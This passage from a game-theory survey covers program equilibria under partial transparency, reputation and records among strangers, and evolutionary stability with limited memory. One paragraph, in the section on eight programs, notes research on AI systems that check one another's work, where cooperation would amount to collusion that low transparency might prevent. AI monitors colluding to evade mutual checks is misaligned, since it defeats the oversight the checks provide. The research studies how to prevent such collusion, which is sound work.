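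Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that see a single bit, provided one can choose the similarity measure to suit the target outcome. Each player submits a program that plays its part of the target outcome if the measure is below 1/2, and otherwise holds the other player to the minmax payoff. The measure is 0 if both players submit exactly these programs and 1 if either submits anything else. This recreates the text-matching program, with the comparison done outside the programs. It sustains the same payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can with the full source code, including 0.8 each in the coordination game.

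A more natural measure narrows the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for threshold programs under these conditions:

- The game is symmetric, and each player's action changes everyone's payoff by fixed amounts, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- The measure treats the two players and their programs alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does.
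- Looking very different reveals nothing about what a program will do. A player can choose any action and still trigger the opponent's response to dissimilar programs as often as any program could.

Under these conditions, the two players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main idea is that a player who gets less could submit a copy of the other's program. The two programs would then look as similar as possible, and that player would usually gain.

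The theorem rules out the unequal payoffs of 2.5 and 0.5, even though they are efficient, meaning no other equilibrium could improve on them. The theorem doesn't apply to the coordination game, where the value of choosing A depends on what the other player does.

It also matters whether both programs observe equally accurately. Suppose Player 2's program has a 1% chance of wrongly seeing a difference between two identical programs, while Player 1's program always sees correctly. There is an equilibrium in which each program cooperates if the other looks like a copy of itself and defects otherwise, so Player 2's program defects by mistake 1% of the time. Player 2 has worse information but gets a higher payoff, 2.01 compared with 1.97 for Player 1.

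Giving programs a measure of their similarity does not raise the payoffs in the worst equilibrium, because programs can ignore the number. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium under every similarity measure. These include mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and, in the coordination game, one equilibrium that gives each player 1 and another that gives each player 2/3.

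Similarity can remove these equilibria under a much stronger assumption. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses an equilibrium concept in which a player considering a change of strategy expects each other player to make the same change with probability b. Switching from mutual defection to cooperation is worth 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which is positive if b > 1/3. In the coordination game, switching from B to A is worth 2b, which is more than 1 if b > 1/2. As b approaches 1, each player's equilibrium payoff must be at least close to what they would get if everyone adopted the best common strategy.

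This guarantee holds for any such equilibrium, but one may not exist. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also gives a symmetric two-player game that has no such equilibrium when both players have the same b, for any b strictly between 0 and 1. The equilibrium concept also drops the usual assumption that other players' strategies stay fixed when one player deviates.

### Can learners find the cooperative equilibria?

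Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with small neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. A network has to reproduce one function with ten inputs and three outputs to cooperate, and another to defect. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns training, each improving its response to the other's current version.

Networks that started from random settings ended up defecting in essentially all 26 runs. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that doesn't respond to similarity, so neither network does better by starting to cooperate.

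In another 28 runs, each network first trained on two easier tasks, playing well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate with similar partners and defect against different ones. When they then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The payoff averaged −2.77 over all 28 runs, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two networks' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the uniqueness theorem.

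The pairs cooperated almost fully after the first stage but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. The experiment shows that partial cooperation can persist among learners that start near it, though those that start from mutual defection don't seem to escape it this way. A method that accounts for how the partner will learn sometimes reached cooperation without the first stage, but its success depended heavily on the random starting point.

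### Beliefs about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues model partial knowledge more generally. Players choose from a fixed, finite library of programs. Each program takes as input a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program in the library, and outputs an action. A transparency map specifies which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit. With full transparency, the belief puts probability 1 on the opponent's actual program, and with no transparency, it is the same whatever the opponent submits.

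Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. If each program receives only the length of the other's source code, a player can write a cooperating program and a defecting program of the same length, so the opponent's program can't reward one and punish the other.

Duclaux and colleagues call such changes undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any action x, the library contains another program that plays x on that belief and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, and nobody randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

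1. Take a program equilibrium in which the players' programs choose a₁ and a₂. Let x be Player 1's best reply to a₂ in the original game.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that plays x on the belief it receives and that looks the same to Player 2's program.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. The switch therefore gives Player 1 the payoff from x against a₂.
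4. In equilibrium Player 1 can't gain by switching, so a₁ must already be a best reply to a₂. By the same argument, a₂ is a best reply to a₁, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
5. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game with programs that ignore their beliefs and always play the equilibrium actions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, hiding this much lowers the best equilibrium payoff from 2 each to 0 each and leaves the worst at 0. In the coordination game, the only remaining equilibria give 2 each and 1 each. Threats that could hold both players to 0.8 no longer work, because the programs can't detect the deviations they would punish. By the same proof, the equilibrium worth 2/3 each would also remain if programs could randomise, so the lowest possible payoff would not rise.

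### Why a leak removes mutual defection and a transparency map does not

The original game's pure equilibria remain equilibria under every transparency map, for the same reason that they do under full transparency. A program that ignores its input does the same thing whatever the other players submit. So no choice of what code to hide can remove the mutual defection equilibrium, or the equilibrium at B in the coordination game.

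Matsui's result avoids this because an informed player can choose again. In the leakage model, Player 2 may plan to defect permanently but abandons that plan on learning of a better offer. In the transparency model, players choose their programs once, before they receive any information, and a program that always defects will do so regardless of the information it receives.

A program equilibrium requires each program to be a best reply only to the program it actually meets, so a defecting program can be part of an equilibrium even if it would reject a good offer from some other program. By contrast, subgame perfection in Matsui's model requires Player 2 to respond sensibly to such an offer, because the leak gives Player 2 a new decision to make.

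### Eight programs and a sharp threshold

Duclaux and colleagues also computed outcomes for levels of transparency between none and full, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as this report. Their library has eight programs: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, the proof-searching programs DUPOC and CUPOD, and four programs that simulate how the opponent would treat certain other programs. One of these four, TitForTatBot, does whatever its opponent would do to the unconditional cooperator.

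At full transparency, and with players free to randomise over the library, they found 21 extreme equilibria. These are the corner points from which one can construct all the other equilibria by mixing. They fall into three groups:

| Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 each |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 each |
| 4 | 0 | 0 each |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The other programs used in these equilibria, the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot, can't sustain cooperation alone because some program in the library exploits each of them.

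To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which programs that earn more than the population average become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator all survived. These three always cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage once the other five programs are gone.

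When transparency is partial, a program's belief gives the most weight to its actual opponent and less weight to other programs the more they differ from that opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured difference in two ways, by how often two programs act differently against the library and by how much editing it takes to turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity removed by a signal drawn from this belief. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal provides about 1.4 bits on average.

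The programs also need a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Each one cooperates if its belief gives a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues call α the program's caution. The table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution | Beliefs based on behaviour | Beliefs based on code |
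|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 and above, there is a fully cooperative equilibrium and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they keep cycling and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that check one another's work. Cooperation between these systems would be collusion, and low transparency could help prevent it.

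These thresholds depend on the caution rule as well as the amount of information. At any transparency above 0, the actual opponent has the highest probability in the belief, so a program could always identify its opponent by picking the most likely one. Cooperation fails at 0.47 because programs that follow the caution rule don't make full use of the belief they receive. Deviations are still detectable there, so the theorem on undetectable deviations doesn't explain the failure.

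### How much can eight programs show?

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. Each library had equilibria with the same three levels of cooperation. Every population reached full cooperation with seven and twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The ten-program library adds one program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and another that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The first cooperates with unconditional defectors, which gives those defectors an advantage over DUPOC. As a result, 23 of the 1,000 populations were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

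The results also depend on an open problem in logic. In two of the pairings, DUPOC would need a short proof that another program will cooperate, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The main results assume that it doesn't. If it does, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation at full transparency, and the single threshold disappears. More transparency could then remove a cooperative equilibrium, because at higher levels of caution full cooperation is possible at some low levels of transparency, impossible at somewhat higher ones, and possible again above those.

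Some findings don't depend on the library. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in any library that contains an unconditional defector. Cooperation between two DUPOCs with enough time to search is also an equilibrium at full transparency, whatever else the library contains.

The thresholds are much less general. An equilibrium in the eight-program library only has to hold against seven alternatives to each program, and adding a ninth program could break it or create a new one. The checks with other libraries covered only full transparency, and all of those libraries included DUPOC. The random starting populations gave DUPOC an average share of one-eighth, so they provide little evidence about a population in which almost everyone already defects. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency supports more cooperation in general.

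## What can strangers achieve when they see only part of each other's record?

In a large population, people often deal with someone they have never met and won't meet again. Theorists model this as random matching, in which players are put into new pairs each round and each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A player who is cheated can't punish the cheater later, so any punishment has to come from other players. Those players can respond only to their own experience or to a record, meaning whatever a new partner can see of a player's past.

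### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can sometimes cooperate without any records. Pei (2023) describes the strategy, called contagion, in *Lecture 16*. Players cooperate until someone defects in one of their matches, and from then on they defect against everybody. Defection therefore spreads from the cheater to a partner, and then to others, until it comes back to the cheater.

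With four players and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, someone who starts defecting gets 3 in the first round, and their partner defects from then on. In the next round, the cheater has a 1/3 chance of meeting that partner again. Otherwise the cheater gets another 3, and after that round all four players defect. Defecting is worth 3 + 6δ/(3 − δ) and cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), so cooperation holds when δ is at least about 0.54, compared with 1/3 for a fixed pair. Larger populations require more patience because the defections take longer to reach the cheater.

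Infected players must also be willing to pass the infection on. Suppose you are one of 100 players and your first partner defects. Defecting against your next partner, who has probably done nothing wrong, gains you 1. But it also speeds up the contagion, and a very patient player loses about 1.2 in later rounds as a result. You would do better to keep cooperating, so the threat isn't credible. With four players, the contagion will soon reach everyone anyway, and defecting is worthwhile. Kandori's theorem deals with the problem by assuming that a player who cooperates against a defector suffers a very large loss. Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

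A single mistake is enough to end cooperation. If each of 100 players defects by accident once in a thousand rounds, the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average, and nearly everyone is defecting about ten rounds later.

Glenn Ellison fixed both weaknesses in 1994 by adding amnesties. After each round, a random number that everyone sees determines whether all players go back to cooperating. The amnesties shorten the punishment, so an infected player gains less by slowing the contagion. At the right rate, they still leave enough punishment to deter the first defection. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and rare accidents do little harm.

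The repair doesn't help if some player always defects. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, take up Ellison's own point that in a large population with even one such "crazy" player, people will assume the contagion has already begun, even if nobody has yet defected against them.

### Why a justified punishment looks like a defection

Records let players punish only the people who cheated. The simplest kind is a first-order record, which lists what a player did in past matches but not what their partners did. Online ratings and credit histories are roughly like this. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, points out that such records are easier to store and use than fuller ones, but don't show whether a player was cheating or punishing a cheater.

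Suppose Bob has cheated someone, and Ann, his next partner, punishes him by defecting. Ann's record now shows a defection. Her next partner, Carla, can't tell whether Ann was punishing a cheater or cheating an honest partner. If Carla punishes every defection, Ann will be punished for punishing Bob, so she may prefer to cooperate with him instead.

Let W be the total future payoff Ann loses by having a defection on her record instead of a cooperation. Bob's action doesn't enter Ann's record, so W is the same whatever Bob does. For records to support cooperation, Ann must want to cooperate with a partner who cooperates and defect against one who defects. W must therefore be more than she gains by defecting against a cooperator, but less than she gains by defecting against a defector.

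To state the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma, economists rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l. The gain from defecting is g against a cooperator and l against a defector, so Ann's two requirements are

g < W < l.

A W that satisfies them exists only if g is less than l. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) proves that if g is at least l, the only strict equilibrium under any first-order record system is for everyone always to defect. An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by choosing any other action.

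The Prisoner's Dilemma used here narrowly fails the condition. Dividing its payoffs by 2 gives 1, 0, 1.5 and −0.5, so g and l are both 0.5. In the original units, Ann gains exactly 1 by defecting whether her partner cooperates or defects, so no W can make her treat cooperators and defectors differently.

A small change in the payoffs is enough to meet this condition. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of −1, defecting would gain 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. Clark and colleagues construct strategies for such cases from a simple count of past defections. For example, players with 0 to 3 defections could cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. Those with 4 to 6 would always defect, those with 7 to 10 would behave like the first group, and so on. Every four defections then lead to three rounds of punishment, and in each round the player loses the 2 from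 mutual cooperation. The average loss is 1.5 per defection, which is more than the gain from defecting against a cooperator but less than the gain from defecting against a defector. When players live long and recording errors are rare, almost everyone cooperates almost all the time.

### Reading a small sample of a stranger's past

Heller and Mohlin reach a similar condition in a different model. Each player sees a few randomly chosen past actions of the current partner, and a small share of the population follows fixed rules regardless of payoff. If g is greater than l, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives, provided players respond only to the sample they see. Without that restriction, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible.

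If g is less than l and players see a sample of at least two of their partner's past actions, full cooperation is possible. Players cooperate when the sample contains no defections and defect when it contains two or more. When it contains exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

Heller and Mohlin analyze the case g = 1 and l = 3, with samples of two actions and a few committed players who choose at random. In equilibrium, one-sixth of the ordinary players defect after seeing a single defection. On average, two future partners see each defection, and each of them has a 1/6 chance of defecting in response. That response lowers the original defector's payoff from 1 to −3, so the expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3.

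The gain from defecting depends on what the sample reveals:

- After no defections, the partner will almost certainly cooperate, so defecting gains 1. This is less than 4/3, so players cooperate.
- After one defection, there is a 1/3 chance that the partner is a committed player, and so a 1/6 chance that the partner will defect. Defecting gains 3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3, so players are indifferent.
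- After two defections, the partner is almost certainly a committed player and will defect half the time. Defecting gains 2, so players defect.

With g = l, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the gain from defecting is the same after every sample. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can still be an equilibrium. Many strategies support it, but none is evolutionarily stable, because a small group of players who switch to another strategy together may do at least as well. Permanent defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

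### Cooperation among indifferent players

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that first-order records can support cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma if players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An indifferent player is willing to cooperate with one partner and defect against another.

In the game used here, players need to see only their partner's last action. They cooperate if the partner cooperated, and otherwise defect with probability r. Defecting gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next match with probability r, so players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting if 3δr = 1. If δ is 0.9, r is about 0.37. Randomising restored cooperation in the same way in the line of helpers.

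Small private differences in payoffs can also undo these equilibria, as they can the one in the line of helpers. *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) shows that Takahashi's result also fails if looking up a partner's record lowers a player's payoff even slightly. A player who is indifferent whatever the record shows then has no reason to look, and if nobody looks, nobody has a reason to keep a good record. Awaya restores cooperation by letting players send each other free messages.

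### Can partners avoid a bad outcome within a match?

Suppose two strangers with good records meet, and each, taking future records into account, prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect otherwise. They face a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is better for both, but an equilibrium of the repeated game might still have them both defect. Clark and colleagues exclude this by considering only coordination-proof equilibria, in which matched players never play one equilibrium of their match when another would be better for both.

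This restriction doesn't rule out permanent defection. If nobody responds to records, a good record has no value, and defecting is the better choice whatever the partner does. The match then has only one equilibrium, so the partners have nothing better to coordinate on. The restriction improves how two partners play with each other, but it takes as given how later partners will respond to their records.

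Seeing only part of a partner's record can also rule out cooperation. Clark and colleagues prove that when records are noisy, g is at least 1 and l is at most g + g², permanent defection is the only coordination-proof equilibrium. If g = 1, for example, cooperation requires l to be more than 2. When g is this large, deterring a defection requires, on average, at least one later match in which both players defect. This worsens the partner's record too, so defections multiply. This can be avoided if some players cooperate with everyone, including defectors, because they add no new defections. But they will do so only if they value their records highly, while others must still be willing to defect against defectors. Both conditions can hold only if l is large enough.

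Heller and Mohlin report a stronger result for players who can exchange messages before each match at a small loss in payoff. If g is less than l and players see at least two past actions, only cooperation is stable. The argument, from earlier work by Arthur Robson, is that a few players in an inefficient population can use a new message to recognise one another and cooperate among themselves, without changing how they treat everyone else. This guarantees cooperation only in the sense of evolutionary stability, and it doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If g is greater than l, no outcome is stable, and the population moves back and forth between cooperation and defection.

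### What should a record leave out?

Kandori's 1992 paper also has a solution to Ann's problem, in which every player carries a label that turns from good to bad only if they defect against someone with a good label. Ann can then punish Bob without damaging her own label. But someone has to update the labels correctly, and Heller and Mohlin find that players can't always work out the labels from the past actions they observe, even if they see what both players did in each match.

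They compare four kinds of record, assuming that players see at least two past matches:

| What a new partner sees | When full cooperation can be an equilibrium | With g = l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own actions | g < l | Possible, but not evolutionarily stable |
| Only whether both players cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | Possible |
| Both players' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 | Possible |
| The player's actions against cooperators only | Always | Possible |

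The last kind of record contains less than the third, since it leaves out what the player did whenever the other player defected, but it supports cooperation in more games. For example, when g = l = 3, a player who cooperates gives up 3 to give the other player 4. Full cooperation is then impossible if players see both sides of every past match, but possible if the record leaves out what a player did to defectors.

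With full information, deterring a defection in this game requires future partners to punish it more than half the time. Most of the lone defections on record then come from ordinary players who were punishing someone. A lone defection is therefore weaker evidence of a bad partner than a mutual one, so players who see a mutual defection respond by defecting. Since defecting against a defector puts a mutual defection on record, a player who does so risks being punished by future partners. If the record omits defections against defectors, players can punish defectors without harming their own reputation.

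Permanent defection is still an equilibrium with all four records, so choosing the right record makes cooperation possible in more games without guaranteeing it.

### Knowing when nobody is watching

Knowing more about what their opponents can observe can also hurt players. *Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives an example in which this knowledge shrinks the range of equilibrium payoffs.

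Suppose, for example, that two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma but see each other's actions in only half the rounds, chosen at random, and learn their payoffs only at the end. In each round, they choose their actions before finding out whether the round is visible. If they follow Grim, a player who defects gains 1 but has a 1/2 chance of ending cooperation. They can cooperate in every round if δ is at least 1/2, which gives them 2 each.

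Now suppose they know in advance which rounds are visible. In a hidden round, no later action can depend on what either player does, so both defect. They can still cooperate in the visible rounds, but the highest equal payoff falls to 1 each. The worst equilibrium payoff is 0 in both cases.

### A less sensitive alarm

*Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) presents a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players see only a noisy public signal of their actions. As the signal becomes less sensitive to those actions, the set of equilibrium payoffs expands, and the best of these payoffs approach full efficiency. This is surprising because a less sensitive signal should make cheating harder to detect.

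Their companion paper, *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006), explains how players can make better use of a public signal through private strategies, which depend on a player's own past actions as well as on the signal. Everyone sees the same signal, but what a player can infer from it can depend on what that player did.

For example, suppose the public signal is an alarm that sounds 90% of the time when both players defect and less often when only one does. Each player usually cooperates but occasionally defects in secret as a test. If the alarm sounds during a test, the tester concludes that the partner probably defected too and starts punishing them. Players ignore the alarm when they are not testing.

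The problem is that the tester's own defection can set off the alarm. If the alarm sounds with probability a when one player defects, patient players can choose the rates of testing and forgiveness so that neither gains by cheating. They then get close to

2 − a/(0.9 − a)

each. The second term is the cost of punishing partners who did nothing wrong. When a is 0.3, the players get about 1.5 each. When a is 0.01, they get about 1.99. An alarm that barely reacts to a lone defection makes a better test, because the tester's own action no longer confuses the result.

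The worst equilibrium is still permanent defection, however sensitive the alarm is.

### How much information does a large group need?

These examples show that leaving out the right information can help people cooperate, but a group can also have too little information to cooperate at all. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, calculate how much a group needs. Their N players form one group and all see the same public signal, so cooperation is limited by the total amount of information rather than by who has it.

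If nobody makes mistakes, one bit of information per round can be enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Suppose a signal shows only whether everybody cooperated. Any single defection changes the signal, so the threat of ending cooperation works as well for a thousand people as for ten.

Mistakes change this in large groups. If each person has a 1% chance of defecting by accident, the other nine members of a group of ten all cooperate about 91% of the time, so one person's choice usually determines the signal. In a group of a thousand, the other 999 all cooperate only about once in 23,000 rounds. In the remaining rounds, someone else sets off the signal anyway, so one more defection doesn't change it.

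Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in the signal by its channel capacity C, which is the most it can reveal on average about what everyone did. They prove that if

(1 − δ)N/C

is large, every Nash equilibrium is close to what players would do if they cared only about the current round. For a fixed δ, the information needed for cooperation therefore grows in proportion to the size of the group.

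Random audits come close to the best possible use of limited information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for audits in a group of N people that requires more information than their lower bound by only a factor of log N. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 1/1,000 chance of being audited in every round, and someone who defects gains 1 but loses 2 in every later round if caught. Leaving accidents aside, the audits deter defection when δ is at least about 0.998. With 100,000 people and still only one audit per round on average, δ must be at least about 0.99998. If the number of audits grows in proportion to the group, the required patience stays the same.

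Punishing the whole group whenever too many people seem to have defected works much less well, because it requires 1/(1 − δ) to be exponentially large in N. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast this with the cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors each member's sales and punishes those who break the rules by fining them or seizing their property. In another paper on cooperation in large groups, they note that contagion is also a collective punishment.

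Bad outcomes also remain possible when players have too little information. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players can then sustain only outcomes close to mutual defection, and in a game like the coordination game, the group can still settle on B.

### Do people use strangers' records?

*Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) tested whether seeing a partner's past play makes people more cooperative. In a laboratory experiment with real payments, participants played an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly changing partners. In theory this information should help, but Kamei and colleagues found that it may not increase cooperation on its own. In their estimates of participants' strategies, some people appeared to always defect, whatever a partner's record showed.

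Committed players matter more among strangers than in a fixed pair, because they make contagion hard to sustain and change what a record reveals about a partner. Heller and Mohlin cite earlier experiments in which people's behaviour matched neither contagion nor the equilibria that rely on indifferent players. They argue that a small share of committed players could explain this, since their presence generally undermines both kinds of equilibrium.

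## Do evolution and learning reach good outcomes when memory is limited?

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium under most limits on what players can see or remember. No single player has a reason to leave an equilibrium, but a population may still move away from one as people copy whatever seems to work, newcomers bring new habits, and learners experiment.

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns strictly more than any rare alternative, called a mutant. A mutant fails if it earns less against natives, the players using the common strategy, than natives earn against each other. If those payoffs are equal, the mutant still fails when natives earn more against mutants than mutants earn against each other. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant earns more than it does, though some may earn the same.

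### The secret handshake

Suppose everyone in a population plays B in the coordination game and earns 1. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson imagines a mutant that carries a signal, which doesn't lower its payoff, and checks whether its partner carries it. The mutants play B with natives, earning 1, and A with each other, earning 2. If mutants make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + x while the natives average 1, so the mutants spread even if they start out rare. Robson's mutant can destroy any evolutionarily stable strategy that has a lower payoff than another evolutionarily stable strategy.

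In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same trick works only for a while. Mutants who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else average 2x, compared with 0 for the natives. Once the mutants are common, an impostor can give their signal and then defect, earning 3 from each of them. If the game is repeated, the mutants can retaliate, and Robson concluded that this seems to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable".

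In a repeated game, players can use their opening move as the signal. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, describes Grim players entering a population that always defects. If only long-run averages matter, newcomers and natives both get 0 against natives, but newcomers get 2 against each other, so any number of them can invade. Discounting makes invasion harder, because a Grim player loses 1 in the first round with each native. At δ = 0.9, Grim does better than permanent defection only if Grim players make up more than about 6% of the population.

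### Populations that punish the handshake

Maskin points out that permanent defection is unusually easy to invade. A population is harder to invade if both players cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and anyone who sees a break in the pattern defects forever. Everyone in this population gets an average payoff of 1. Newcomers can recognise each other only by doing something the natives don't, and the natives respond with permanent defection.

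If newcomers make up a share x of the population, they average 2x, because they get 2 from each other and 0 from natives. Natives average 1 − x, so newcomers do better only if they already make up more than a third of the population. A mutant that keeps to the pattern avoids the punishment but earns no more than the natives. Adding more rounds of defection to the pattern brings the natives' average payoff as close to 0 as one likes, and the pattern still resists invasion for the same reasons.

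### Rare mistakes

Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, showed that this protection is undermined if players occasionally choose the wrong action by accident. These mistakes eventually break the alternating pattern, and two natives then defect forever.

Maskin describes a mutant that behaves exactly like the natives until that happens. It then cooperates for one round as a signal. If its partner does the same, it cooperates from then on, and otherwise it defects forever. Against a native it averages 0 after the break, which is also what the natives get. Against another mutant it averages almost 2. The signal doesn't lower the mutant's long-run average because the natives are already punishing as hard as they can.

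Axel Bernergård's 2010 notes on the paper give the general proof. In it, an outcome is efficient only if it gives the highest total payoff, which is stricter than Pareto efficiency. Players care about long-run average payoffs, mistakes are extremely rare, and strategies are finitely complex, which Bernergård takes to mean that a machine with finitely many states could carry them out.

1. Take an evolutionarily stable strategy and find the history after which it gives a player the lowest average from then on. Call this average v. A lowest value exists because the strategy has finitely many states.
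2. Suppose no efficient outcome gives a player v. A mutant can then copy the strategy everywhere except after that history, where it signals. If the partner answers, both move to efficient play. If not, the mutant goes back to copying the natives.
3. The failed signal does no lasting harm, since no history leads to an average below v. Mutants who meet each other gain, so they invade, which contradicts stability.
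4. Some efficient outcome must therefore give a player v. The start of the game is also a history, so players who make no mistakes get at least v from the beginning.

In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coordination game, the only efficient outcome in this sense is 2 each, so every evolutionarily stable strategy of finite complexity gives each player 2. Memory must be finite, but it can have any finite number of states. With infinitely many states, there might be no worst history, and a strategy could perhaps answer every signal with something slightly worse than before.

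Such strategies also exist. Fudenberg and Maskin's example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is perfect tit-for-tat, in which players cooperate unless their last choices differed. A player who always defects against it alternates between payoffs of 3 and 0, averaging 1.5. Norman's work also favours perfect tit-for-tat. Maskin reports that a later paper with Fudenberg extends the results to players who discount future payoffs slightly and make mistakes with a small, fixed probability.

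The guarantee is weaker where interests conflict. In the battle of the sexes, one efficient outcome gives a player only 1, so the theorem guarantees only about 1, although taking turns would give each player 1.5. Maskin also describes a game in which a stable strategy gives each player 2, for a total of 4, even though outcomes with a total of 5 are available. After a deviation, the deviator gets 1 forever and the other player gets 4. That punishment already gives the highest possible total, so mutants who signal during it can't move to an outcome with a higher one.

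### Machines that lose their unused states

Without mistakes, a preference for simple machines can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) uses a modified definition of evolutionary stability that compares machines by their average payoff in the whole population and favors the one with fewer states only when payoffs tie. Under this definition, only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable, even when different machines coexist.

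The argument has three steps:

1. Mutants that drop an idle punishment state spread, just as Rubinstein's players drop Grim's. The alternating strategy loses its unforgiving state in the same way.
2. Now a newcomer can signal safely. Whatever state the signal puts a native in, it is one that natives pass through when they play each other. If the native doesn't respond, the newcomer can follow the natives' usual path from there and get their usual long-run average.
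3. Newcomers who recognise each other switch to the outcome with the highest total. Their machines may need extra states, but payoff comes first, so they still invade.

A population made up entirely of TAT-FOR-TIT can be viable. This two-state automaton opens with a defection, which keeps its punishment state from being idle.

Volij's *In defense of DEFECT* (2001) objects that the result depends on how one combines payoffs and complexity. Binmore and Samuelson average the payoffs over all partners before they count states. Volij applies the ranking within each match and then averages over matches, as expected utility theory requires. A Grim player who enters a population of defectors then does slightly worse than a defector in nearly every match, because the payoff is the same but Grim needs an extra state. If Grim players are rare enough, their matches with each other can't make up for this.

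With this change, the one-state machine that always defects is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Volij's proof shows that for any machine with two or more states, there is another of the same size that makes the same moves in the same order but ignores its partner's moves. The second machine earns the same payoff as the first, so natural selection can't keep it out. But the best reply to a machine that ignores its partner's moves is to always defect, which takes only one state.

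Volij also considers learners, who look at a sample of the machines that others used in the previous period and pick a best reply among machines with at most some fixed number of states. With probability one, the population ends up always defecting, which is the worst equilibrium. This result depends on the players' preference for smaller machines.

The difference between the two definitions matters when each state carries a fixed penalty. If a state lowers a player's average payoff by 0.01, Grim players earn 2x − 0.02, where x is their share of the population, and defectors earn −0.01, so Grim can invade only if its share is above 0.5%. This threshold shrinks to zero as the penalty does. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) shows that for any positive penalty, permanent defection is evolutionarily stable and resists all mutants below some fixed share. The paper also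 extends a theorem by Cooper (1996), who found that neutrally stable strategies can support approximately any payoff between mutual defection and full cooperation. Yet in the paper's simulations with small penalties, populations keep moving between strategies with different levels of cooperation, because mutants that do only slightly worse than the existing population can still spread by chance.

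### Stepping stones out of every equilibrium

Chance matters even more when extra states carry no penalty and nobody makes mistakes. García and van Veelen (2016) prove in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be upset by what they call an indirect invasion. A mutant that does exactly as well as the natives drifts in by chance, and then a different mutant exploits the change.

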